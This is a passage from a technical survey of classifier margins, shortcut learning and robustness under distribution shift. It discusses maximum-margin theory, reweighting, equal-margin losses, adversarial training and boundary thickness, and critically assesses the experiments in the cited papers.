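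This is consistent with the displacement guarantee. The maximum-margin classifier tolerates any displacement of its training examples shorter than 6.6, whereas the stable-feature classifier fails once the second coordinate drops by more than 1. But reversing the shortcut moves an input by 20, and the new exception is 17.3 from the nearest training example, so the guarantee covers neither. The maximum-margin classifier gets its wide margin by relying on the coordinate that the shift reverses.

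The failure depends on the noise, as different values of the exception's third coordinate show.

| Noise in the exception | Largest geometric margin | Score of a new exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 2.62 | −0.71 |
| 17.3 | 6.62 | −0.95 |

Without extra noise dimensions in the input, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut completely. This explains an apparent contradiction with *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that ordinary training learns only the stable feature when that feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues point out that the inputs in that paper had no extra noise dimensions. Ahuja and colleagues also wrote that, although the maximum-margin classifier seems to solve their two-dimensional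 example, nothing guarantees this when labels are noisy and the features are mixed together.

### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues covers n training examples, k of them exceptions. It says that there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, the maximum-margin weights satisfy

B·w_shortcut > w_stable

with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k). The shortcut then contributes more to the score than the stable feature does.

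The proof compares the lengths of weight vectors that give every training example a score margin of at least 1. To memorise the exceptions, add up their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and use a multiple of the sum as the noise weights. The score of each exception then rises in proportion to d, because its own noise vector is part of the sum. The effect on any other example is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel, and it grows only as √(kd). When d is large, one can therefore correct the exceptions almost without disturbing the rest. The squared length of the whole weight vector is about

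1/B² + 4k/d,

compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. With B = 10, k = 1 and d = 300 this is 0.023, which matches the shortcut-and-noise classifier in the example. Puli and colleagues then show that every separating classifier that relies more on the stable feature has a longer weight vector.

For a new exception, the noise contributes zero on average, so the score margin is centred on w_stable − B·w_shortcut. This centre is negative, so the classifier gets fewer than half of new exceptions right.

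Earlier work had often blamed shortcut learning on models with more parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues rightly emphasise that their theorem also applies to models with fewer. But the constant C₁ in their proof is more than five million, so with fewer dimensions than examples, the theorem only covers datasets in which fewer than one example in a hundred million is an exception. The real threshold is probably far lower, but the theorem does not establish what it is.

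### The simulation is not at the maximum-margin limit

Puli and colleagues also ran a simulation with 300 dimensions, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples. The shortcut agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent of the time in the test data. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model trained with cross-entropy classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40 per cent of the test examples. It was right on about 90 per cent of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent of those where it did not.

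They attribute this result to the preference for a maximum margin. However, the maximum-margin classifier for these data would not fail in this way, as a short calculation shows. Scale its weight vector w so that the stable weight is 1. The KKT conditions make w a sum of training examples with coefficients that are not negative. The coefficients add up to 1, because the stable coordinate of every example is 1 after multiplication by the label. It follows that every score margin is at least ||w||². Now average the score margins of the k exceptions. If u is the noise part of w and v is the average noise vector of the exceptions, then

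1 − B·w_shortcut + u·v ≥ ||w||² ≥ 1 + ||u||².

Therefore B·w_shortcut ≤ u·v − ||u||², which is never more than ||v||²/4, or about d/(4k).

The simulation had about 300 noise dimensions and 100 exceptions, so the limit is about 0.75, which is less than the stable weight of 1. The maximum-margin classifier would therefore get more than half of new exceptions right. The trained model got only about 30 per cent right, so it was still far from the maximum-margin direction, even though its training loss was around 10⁻⁹.

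Slow convergence is one possible reason, and the optimiser may be another. Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for a version of the simulation with a weight penalty. If they used a similar optimiser here, training would have favoured a margin that measures the size of the weights by the largest single one. Spreading many small weights over the noise adds little to that size.

The same calculation shows that their argument can hold in this model only if there are more than four noise dimensions per exception. Otherwise, the maximum-margin classifier cannot rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. The condition can be met with fewer dimensions than examples, but only if exceptions are rare. The penalised version, with 800 dimensions and 1,000 examples, meets it. A tiny penalty raised test accuracy to about 50 per cent, and larger penalties made it worse. Puli and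 colleagues suggest that a penalty favours the shortcut because the shortcut's large scale lets a small weight have a large effect.

### Shortcuts learned early and lost slowly

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) had already separated the effects of the maximum-margin boundary from the effects of incomplete training. Its simplest dataset has no noise, a stable feature equal to the label, and a shortcut equal to ±B. All four combinations of label and shortcut occur, so the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, however strongly it correlates with the label.

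Gradient descent nevertheless starts by learning the shortcut. While all the losses are still similar, every example pulls equally hard, and the examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label outnumber the others. As the shortcut's contribution s to the score grows, the exceptions pull harder. With the exponential loss and a fraction p of examples in agreement, the two pulls on the shortcut weight balance when

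p·e^(−s) = (1 − p)·e^s, so s = ½ log(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, s settles at about 1.1. The shortcut loses influence only because the stable feature's contribution keeps growing, roughly as log t. Nagarajan and colleagues proved more generally that, for data whose maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, the shortcut's relative influence falls as 1/log t, multiplied by a factor that is zero when p is one half and grows as the correlation strengthens.

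On the four-point dataset, reversing the correlation causes no errors once training accuracy is 100 per cent, because every combination has already appeared in training. Changing the shortcut's size can still cause errors. If the stable feature contributes 6 to the score, a shortcut six times as large as in training is enough to flip the prediction.

To test this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one where a shortcut agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large as the other. Repeating examples adds no new points, so it cannot change a maximum-margin boundary. Yet networks trained on the unbalanced data were more vulnerable when the shortcut changed, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The imbalance must therefore have affected them through the course of training.

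### When many examples are harder to fit than few

Nagarajan and colleagues also found a reason why the maximum-margin boundary itself can use a shortcut, even without explicit noise features. Suppose each image has stable features and a shortcut equal to ±1, and call the examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label exceptions. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score margin of at least 1 without the shortcut, and let w_few be the shortest that does this for the exceptions alone. In experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, the length of the required weight vector grew with the number of examples, perhaps because larger datasets contain more unusual images. When exceptions are rare, w_few is therefore much shorter than w_all. A classifier can keep its weight vector shorter by using the shortcut for most examples and the stable features mainly for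 the exceptions.

With r = ||w_few||/||w_all||, and under some simplifying conditions on the data, they proved that

1 − 2√r ≤ w_shortcut ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's score margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If r is 0.9, the shortcut weight is at most 0.11, and reversing the shortcut lowers the margin only slightly.

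On a two-class version of MNIST, the more strongly the shortcut correlated with the class in training, the less accurate a maximum-margin classifier was after the shortcut was reversed. Deep networks behaved similarly. When a coloured line was correlated with the class in CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy once that correlation changed.

Another experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, most of them tinted blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and label. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test image was green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. Checking that an obvious attribute is uncorrelated with the label therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts.

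Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight does not imply poor accuracy, because the stable feature may outweigh it. In their simulation with 200 dimensions instead of 300, the model used the shortcut and still classified every test example correctly.

### Larger models and noisy features

In many real tasks, no single feature predicts the label perfectly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using two image datasets that later work often uses. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. In CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where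 the classifier does worst.

"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) tested models of different sizes, giving more weight to the loss on small groups. On CelebA, the smallest network made errors on the training data but reached a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4 per cent. Wide networks fitted all the training data, and their worst-group accuracy fell below 40 per cent, although their average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4 per cent, while models that fitted the training set perfectly reached at most 57.6 per cent.

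The explanation again involves memorisation. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise the exceptions, while one that uses a noisy stable feature has to memorise every example, in any group, for which that feature is misleading. If exceptions are rare and the shortcut is less noisy than the stable feature, using the shortcut leaves fewer examples to memorise. In a linear model with many noise dimensions, memorising more examples requires a longer weight vector, so the maximum-margin solution favours the shortcut.

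Sagawa and colleagues proved that, under such conditions, the maximum-margin classifier gets at most one third accuracy on its worst group. In a comparable case without the noise dimensions, logistic regression with reweighted groups gets more than three quarters on its worst group. The proof requires strong conditions, including at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, but their simulations showed the same pattern with one exception in ten.

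### Why reweighting fails in the limit

Giving exceptions more weight in the loss, an obvious remedy, does not change the limit of gradient descent on cross-entropy when the data are separable. Suppose exceptions make up a tenth of the data and each one's loss is multiplied by 9, so that both groups count equally. This has the same effect on the boundary as including each exception nine times, and the maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples lie.

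The exponential tail gives another way to see this. At large score margins,

9e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log 9)),

so an example with a weight of 9 pulls as hard as an unweighted one whose score margin is 2.2 lower. As all the score margins grow without limit, a fixed difference of 2.2 stops mattering.

Removing examples, by contrast, can change the boundary. With fewer typical examples, a model gains less from using the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until all the groups were the same size, which left only 3.4 per cent of CelebA. A large network trained on this remainder reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9 per cent, over 10 points better than the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting.

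Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, kept all the data and changed the tail of the loss instead. For score margins m above some threshold β, their loss is

1/(m − β + 1)^α,

where α is a positive number. Because this tail is polynomial and not exponential, the weights never become irrelevant. They proved that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction that minimises the weighted sum of 1/m^α. With α = 1 and two examples of equal length at right angles to each other, a weight of 8 on one of them doubles its margin relative to the other. The maximum-margin classifier gives them equal margins whatever the weights.

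This cube-root relation also helps to explain why, in their theory, the standard correction for class imbalance is too weak in high dimensions. They considered a shift in which one class is τ times as common as the other in training, but the two are equally common in use. The standard correction gives each example of the rare class a weight of τ. Because examples in high dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, that weight increases an example's influence only by a factor of about τ^(1/3). Balancing the classes therefore requires a weight of τ³, which for a ratio of 10 to 1 is about 1,000 instead of 10.

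With such weights and α = 1, the test error tends to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one eighth. This proves that a wide margin can be the wrong goal under a distribution shift. But the shift changes how common each class is and leaves the relationship between the shortcut and the label unchanged. The method also requires knowing in advance which examples will become more common.

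Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks well past the point of 100 per cent training accuracy. Weighting barely affected cross-entropy but improved results with the new loss, whose test accuracy was up to 9 percentage points higher than that of weighted cross-entropy. The tests used cats and dogs in unequal numbers and a small subset of CelebA, with ten runs for each setting. Weighting also helped cross-entropy when training stopped early, as expected if the problem arises in the limit of long training. Discarding data until the groups were balanced also gave competitive results.

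### Equal score margins instead of wide ones

Puli and colleagues propose a different goal, giving every example the same score margin, which does not require knowing the exceptions. A classifier that uses only a perfect stable feature meets this goal. They proved the converse in their model. If there are fewer dimensions than training examples and every example has a score margin of exactly b, then with probability 1 the weights are (0, b, 0, …, 0), so the classifier uses only the stable feature. Any other solution would need noise weights that exactly cancel the shortcut's effect on every example, and with random noise no such weights exist when the examples outnumber the weights.

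Adding a third example, (10, 1, 5), to the worked case does not change the maximum-margin weights, because they already give that example a score margin of 1.56. Requiring equal score margins for all three examples leaves only weights of the form (0, b, 0), which classify new exceptions correctly. With only the original two examples, though, the maximum-margin weights also give equal score margins. So equal score margins do not guarantee that a model ignores the shortcut when it has more parameters than examples, as most neural networks do.

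To encourage equal score margins, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall up to some score margin and rise beyond it. One of them is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²,

which is lowest at a score margin of about 1.18 when λ = 0.1. An example with a larger margin than this pulls the weights back. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this loss earlier under the name spectral decoupling, with a different explanation of why it works. Another proposal replaces m in the logistic loss by m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is the function that converts scores into probabilities. This expression is largest at m = 1.278T and falls after that.

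In the simulation where cross-entropy failed, these losses raised test accuracy to 100 per cent or close to it within 5,000 passes. The maximum-margin classifier would also have relied mainly on the stable feature there, so the advantage may come partly from speed. The new losses reach their minimum at finite weights, so training does not depend on slow logarithmic growth.

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy for cross-entropy and for the best of four such losses. The last two columns show the results when they chose settings without information about the groups.

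| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Best new loss | Cross-entropy, groups unknown | Best new loss, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 82.8% | 57.5% | 76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset, in both settings. Another method trains a model, finds its mistakes and retrains with more weight on them. It did equally well on CivilComments when the groups were known, but fell to 53.4 per cent when they were unknown.

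The experiments make a good case for the new losses but do not prove that unequal score margins caused the errors. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the cross-entropy runs on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Picking the best of four losses by test accuracy also inflates the result. Because the classes were very unequal in size, the new losses had separate settings for each class, and so more to tune. The networks were too large for the uniqueness theorem to apply. Some CelebA labels are also visibly wrong, so the stable feature there is not perfect.

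### Large learning rates and captions

Cross-entropy can do much better with different training settings. Puli and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate and weight decay changed its worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. They suggest that high values of both make training unstable enough to keep score margins from growing, which would have a similar effect to their own losses.

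Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested learning rates much more widely. They trained several kinds of network on artificial datasets with shortcuts, and on CelebA and Waterbirds, and found that larger learning rates consistently reduced reliance on shortcuts, up to the point where training broke down. Large learning rates matched or beat changes to batch size, momentum and weight penalties, and also focal loss, which concentrates on difficult examples. The main comparison did not include the equal-margin losses.

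Their explanation differs from that of Puli and colleagues. Networks usually learn the shortcut first, and a large learning rate then makes the scores grow quickly. The network becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions, so they dominate the gradient, which pushes the network away from the shortcut. Suppose 2.5 per cent of examples are exceptions with a margin of −1, and the rest have a margin of +1. Under the logistic loss, the exceptions then supply about 7 per cent of the total gradient magnitude. If the margins grow to −5 and +5, their share rises to 79 per cent.

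In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that exceptions reached during training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that large learning rates help by keeping scores small. Both effects could still occur at different stages, since exceptions dominate the loss early in training, while Puli and colleagues are concerned with how far score margins grow later. Either way, the benefit of large learning rates comes from the course of training, not from the maximum-margin limit, which for a linear classifier on separable data is the same for every sufficiently small step size.

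A more radical remedy is to train without class labels. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, is more robust to many shifts than classifiers trained on labels. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified linear version of this training, using the data model of Sagawa and colleagues, in which the stable feature varies more than the shortcut. Logistic training on labels learned the shortcut, whereas matching images to detailed captions favoured the stable feature because it varied more. Captions that contained only the class label did not help. The paper also cites an earlier finding that CLIP loses some of its advantage when researchers train a linear classifier on its image features with labelled data. The way this last classifier is trained can therefore bring back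 some of the reliance on shortcuts, even when the features are robust.

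## Training neural networks for wider margins, and the results under corrupted or new inputs

Researchers have tried to widen the margins of neural networks by changing the output layer, penalising short distances to the decision boundary and training on deliberately altered images. They have evaluated the resulting networks with adversarial attacks, corruption benchmarks and transfer tests. Corruption benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C apply noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage to ordinary test images, without targeting any particular network. Transfer tests reuse a network's features to recognise classes absent from its training data.

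### An SVM as the output layer

The simplest change affects only the last layer. Tang (2013), in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines*, replaced the usual softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities for cross-entropy, with one linear SVM per class. If h is the vector of features from the last hidden layer, each SVM minimises

½||w||² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yₙ(w·hₙ))²,

where yₙ is +1 for images of its class and −1 for all others, and C sets the price of a violation. The gradient of this loss also trains the earlier layers. Squaring the hinge loss smooths out its kink at a score margin of 1, and examples beyond that point still have no influence.

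| Test error | Softmax | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99% | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 11.9% |
| Facial expressions | 29.9% | 28.8% |

The difference on MNIST is 12 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, Tang checked whether the SVM version did better only because it was easier to optimise. When a softmax network started from the SVM network's weights, its error gradually rose back towards 14 per cent, so the SVM version's lower error seems to have come from the loss itself. Tang did not test shifted images or measure margins.

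An SVM output layer widens only the feature margin. Suppose class −1 is at (−1, −0.01) and class +1 is at (1, 0.01). A network with the single feature 1000x₂ has a feature margin of 10 but an input margin of 0.01, while a boundary at x₁ = 0 would have an input margin of 1. The penalty on ||w|| does not prevent this, because it applies only to the last layer. It even favours steep features, because if the earlier layers double the features, w can be half as long and still give the same scores. The first version of differential training failed on neural networks for a similar reason.

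Tang's SVMs may not maximise even the margin in feature space. They handle the offset by appending a 1 to each feature vector, so the objective penalises the offset. The cross-entropy limit in the earlier example also penalised the offset, which tilted the boundary.

### Margins added to the softmax scores

Another method keeps cross-entropy but subtracts a constant a from the score of the correct class, so that class needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. With two classes and a score margin of m, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−(m − a))). On its own, the subtraction has little effect, because at large score margins it multiplies every example's gradient by about eᵃ. Since this factor is the same for all examples, a linear classifier trained on separable data still converges to the same boundary.

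The constant matters more if the scores cannot grow. Some losses therefore divide the features and each class's weight vector by their lengths. The score of a class is then s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors and s is a fixed scale. The correct class gets s(cos θ − a) instead, so the network must gather the features of each class into a narrower cone to keep the loss low. Khazem (2026) notes in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* that such losses are most common in face recognition. They also act on the features, so the input margin can still be small if the feature map is steep.

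### Penalising the estimated distance to the boundary

To widen the input margin directly, a loss needs an estimate of the distance from an input to the boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, treated the network as linear around each input. Moving the input x by δ changes the difference between the scores of the correct class y and another class i by about δ·(∇f_y − ∇f_i), where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the input. The shortest move that makes the scores equal therefore has a length of about

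d = |f_y(x) − f_i(x)| / ||∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)||.

For a linear classifier, this formula gives the exact distance. In the example with the steep feature, the score difference is 10 and the gradient is 1,000, so the formula gives the true input margin, 0.01. The loss is max(0, γ − d) for a correctly classified example and max(0, γ + d) for a misclassified one, where γ is the target distance. Elsayed and colleagues also applied this loss to hidden layers, using a layer's activations in place of x. Their networks did best when they applied it to several layers at once.

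This loss is less like an SVM than it looks, for two reasons. First, to save computation, training treats the gradient in the denominator as a constant during each update. An update therefore raises the score difference, with more weight on examples where the slope is gentle, but does not directly make the network less steep. On MNIST, the full calculation gave almost the same accuracy. Second, γ was set to 200 or 1,000 on MNIST, although two images can be at most 28 apart in Euclidean distance if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unless the estimate of d is far too high, the input penalty then never reaches zero and pushes every example away from the boundary, not just the closest ones.

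On ordinary test images, the new loss was about as accurate as cross-entropy. When Elsayed and colleagues gave 80 per cent of the MNIST training images a wrong label, the new loss reached 96.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.9 per cent for cross-entropy. A hinge loss on the scores did worse than both.

The new loss also raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 33 to 44 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On MNIST, the best version correctly classified 90 per cent of adversarial images made with a separate cross-entropy network, compared with 67 per cent for a cross-entropy network. The MNIST comparison may exaggerate the advantage, since adversarial images often work best on networks similar to the one used to make them.

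The distance estimate can be badly wrong when the score is curved. Suppose the score is 1 − x², with the boundary at x = 1 and x = −1. At x = 0.1 the score is 0.99 and its slope has size 0.2, so the estimated distance is 4.95, but the true distance is 0.9. A network can therefore achieve a large estimated margin by keeping its score flat just around each training image, which also leaves simple attacks without a useful gradient. Ding, Sharma and colleagues wrote in *MMA Training* (2018) that methods based on such estimates had not achieved strong robustness.

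*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) separates an image's original score margin from its drift, which is how far the loss of margin under attack departs from the linear prediction. Across 42 pretrained image networks, drift under a short attack helped predict which networks would fail most under a longer one. A wide margin on the original image is therefore not enough to predict how well a network will withstand a longer attack.

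### Adversarial training as margin widening

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the altered version within a distance ε that has the highest loss, and then trains the network to lower the loss on that version. Ding and colleagues showed how this relates to the input margin, which is the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If an image has a score margin of 2, and that score margin falls by 1 for every unit the image moves towards the boundary, then the boundary is 2 units away.

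With ε = 1, the worst altered image has a score margin of 1. Training raises this value, which moves the set of inputs with a score margin of 1 farther from the original image. That set is closer to the image than the boundary is, so its distance is a lower bound on the input margin. With ε = 3, the worst altered image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, with a score margin of −1. Training then moves the set of inputs with that score margin farther from the image. This set lies beyond the boundary, so its distance is only an upper bound on the input margin, and raising it need not widen the margin. The best ε therefore differs from image to image.

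To avoid choosing one ε for all images, Ding and colleagues minimised

Σ max(0, d_max − dᵢ)

over the correctly classified examples, plus the ordinary loss on the others. Here dᵢ is the input margin of example i and d_max is a cap beyond which the example needs no more room. They proved that lowering the loss at the nearest point on the boundary increases dᵢ. Once that point has moved to the correct side, the nearest boundary point must be farther away. In practice they approximated the nearest point with a PGD attack, followed by a search along the line the attack had found.

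They applied the cross-entropy loss at that point and proved that its gradient there points in the same direction as that of a smoothed score margin, so lowering either one widens the input margin. The method that increases the input margin most directly therefore keeps cross-entropy but evaluates it at different inputs during training.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method matched the best adversarially trained networks without careful tuning of ε. These were adversarial tests, so they do not show whether the networks also handled fog or a new camera better. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 93 to 83 per cent. After this training, the network classified 55 per cent of images correctly under attack.

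### Boundary thickness

A margin depends on where the predicted class changes, not on how quickly the probabilities change around that point. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that includes the second property. Take two inputs x_r and x_s that the network assigns to classes i and j, and let g be the probability of class i minus that of class j. The boundary thickness is the average, over many such pairs, of

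||x_r − x_s|| × (the fraction of the line between them on which α < g < β).

In most of their experiments, x_r was a training image, x_s was an adversarial version of it, α was 0 and β was 0.75. Thickness was then the distance over which the network's preference for the original class fell from 0.75 to zero.

The margin is the special case of boundary thickness in which α = 0, β = 1, x_s is the boundary point nearest to x_r, and the smallest value over the dataset replaces the average. The network predicts class i everywhere between the two points, so the whole segment counts, and its length is the distance from x_r to the boundary.

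But thickness and margin can move in opposite directions. For a two-class linear classifier with α = 0 and β = 0.75, the thickness is 1.95/||w||, as long as the line between the two inputs covers that range of g. In the one-dimensional example with classes at 0 and 10, setting w = 1 and b = −5 puts the boundary at 5, as does setting w = 100 and b = −500. The margin is 5 in both cases, but the thickness falls from 1.95 to 0.02. As gradient descent on cross-entropy continues on separable data, the margin approaches its maximum while the thickness shrinks towards zero.

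Mixup, a common training technique, makes the boundary thicker. It trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog gets a label with those probabilities. The network's predicted probabilities should then change evenly along the line between the two images. Yang and colleagues divided the range of g from −1 to 1 into 2c equal intervals, each covering part of the line, and proved that an even change makes the shortest part as long as possible. The parts cannot add up to more than the line's length D, so at least one is no longer than D/(2c), and an even change makes every part exactly that long.

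They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10. For every type, mixup gave the thickest boundaries and the best accuracy on corrupted images, followed by training with weight decay and then training without it. They also tested noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two images being mixed with pure noise, labelled as a separate class. The attack in the last row could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels.

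| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 96.0% | 94.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Corrupted images | 78.5% | 83.6% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| PGD attack | 2.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The mixup network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified most corrupted images but almost none of the adversarially perturbed ones, so success on a corruption benchmark is not evidence of adversarial robustness. Noisy mixup improved accuracy on both kinds of image on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.2 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6.1 points.

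These experiments do not show that thickness caused the improvement. Noisy mixup trains on noise, and some of the corrupted images are noisy, so the training could help regardless of its effect on the boundary. Yang and colleagues also compared adversarially trained networks and found that thickness tracked their robustness while margin did not. They estimated margin along the direction of an attack. The smallest margin was close to zero in every network because some images lay almost on the boundary.

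### Recent results on corrupted images

Khazem's method adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first is a margin penalty, the squared hinge max(0, 1 − m)², where m is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The second penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and for a copy with mild noise and blur added.

| ResNet-50 accuracy | Cross-entropy | Khazem's method |
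|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 87.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 63.4% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 20.0% | 24.6% |

The method raised accuracy on corrupted images by about as much as on ordinary ones for CIFAR-10, and by less for CIFAR-100, so corruption still lowered accuracy by about as many points as before. For weather effects and digital artefacts, which the training copies did not contain, the gains on CIFAR-10 were only 0.8 and 1.3 points. AugMix, a data augmentation method without a margin term, did better on every group of corruptions in the same comparison.

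Khazem did not test the margin penalty alone on corrupted images. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, with a different network, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 75.5 to 75.9 per cent, the consistency term alone raised it to 76.2, and the two together raised it to 77.7. The results are also hard to rely on because the improvement on CIFAR-10 is 3.6 points in the main comparison but averages only 0.7 in the breakdown by type of corruption. The cross-entropy baseline was weak too. Six years earlier, the mixup networks of Yang and colleagues had been far more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

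Khazem's theory is sounder than this evidence. It is a form of the displacement guarantee, which says that a prediction cannot change within a distance of m/L of the input, where m is the score margin and L is an upper bound on how fast the score differences change near the input. In the experiments, the average score margin rose by 58 per cent and sensitivity to random noise fell by 28 per cent. But sensitivity to random noise is a poor estimate of L, because most of the noise lies in directions other than the steepest one. For a single linear score on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, this estimate would be too low by a factor of about 70.

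*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares optimisers instead of losses. Networks trained with Muon were more accurate than those trained with Adam or SGD on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths. In most layers, a probe that predicted the class from the layer's activations also had a larger average score margin with Muon. These margins were measured on the corrupted images, where a positive margin means a correct answer, so they partly repeat the accuracy result. It is therefore still unclear whether Muon's advantage comes from wider margins.

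### Margins that depend on direction

Even an accurate input margin is a single distance, while a shift has a direction. For a linear classifier, the distance from x to the boundary in a direction u of length 1 is

|w·x + b| / |w·u|.

The margin along u is smallest when u is parallel to w and infinite when u is at right angles to it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured similar differences in neural networks in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* and the longer *Hold me tight!*. In the synthetic experiment mentioned earlier, the median margin was 2.5 along the direction that separated the classes and 12.4 among the noise directions.

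The researchers split each image into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark (low) to pixel-level detail (high), and used DeepFool to find the shortest change within each band that altered the prediction. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even, which suggested that the network was also using fine detail. When the researchers swapped high and low frequencies in every image and retrained, the pattern on MNIST and ImageNet largely reversed, so it depends on the data and not just the architecture.

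They then made a copy of CIFAR-10 without the high frequencies. To a person, the filtered pictures look almost the same.

| Training images | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 27% |
| Filtered | About 90% | About 90% |

The same difference between datasets severely reduces accuracy in one direction but does no harm in the other. The first network's boundaries were close to the images along the high frequencies, so removing this detail moved many images across a boundary. The second network had learned to classify without the detail, so adding it back did not hurt. Measuring only the size of the shift would not have revealed this asymmetry.

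Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the shift as very small, with an average distance of 0.025 between a test image and its filtered copy. A shift that small would be unlikely to cause so many errors unless the network's margins were extraordinarily small. It seems more plausible that 0.025 is a typical change per pixel value, in which case the whole image moves by about 1.4. That is more than the distance of 1 they give as the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10.

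The filtered network's insensitivity to high frequencies is surprising because its training data contained none, and Melamed and colleagues later showed that random initial weights can leave the boundary close to the data in such unused directions. However, their theory covers fully connected networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, and each filter responds to a range of frequencies, so training on low frequencies may also have changed its response to high ones.

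A small margin along a useful feature is not necessarily a defect, because a classifier that uses a feature must have a boundary somewhere along it. But networks do not always use the feature that allows the widest margin. In another synthetic dataset from *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, a straight boundary across one feature could leave a margin of at most 1, while a more complicated boundary along a second feature could leave 5. The network used the first feature, and switched to the second only when the straight boundary's largest possible margin was below about 0.5.

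On CIFAR-10, adversarial training unexpectedly increased margins most at high frequencies, although the training attacks altered mostly low frequencies. The researchers suggest that the network stopped using some of its earlier features because the attacks made them unreliable. One therefore cannot tell from the attacks alone which shifts adversarial training will help with.

### When the classes are new

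A wide margin between known classes may not help much in distinguishing new ones. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with nine losses and regularisers. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them for each of eight other datasets, including food, flowers and car models.

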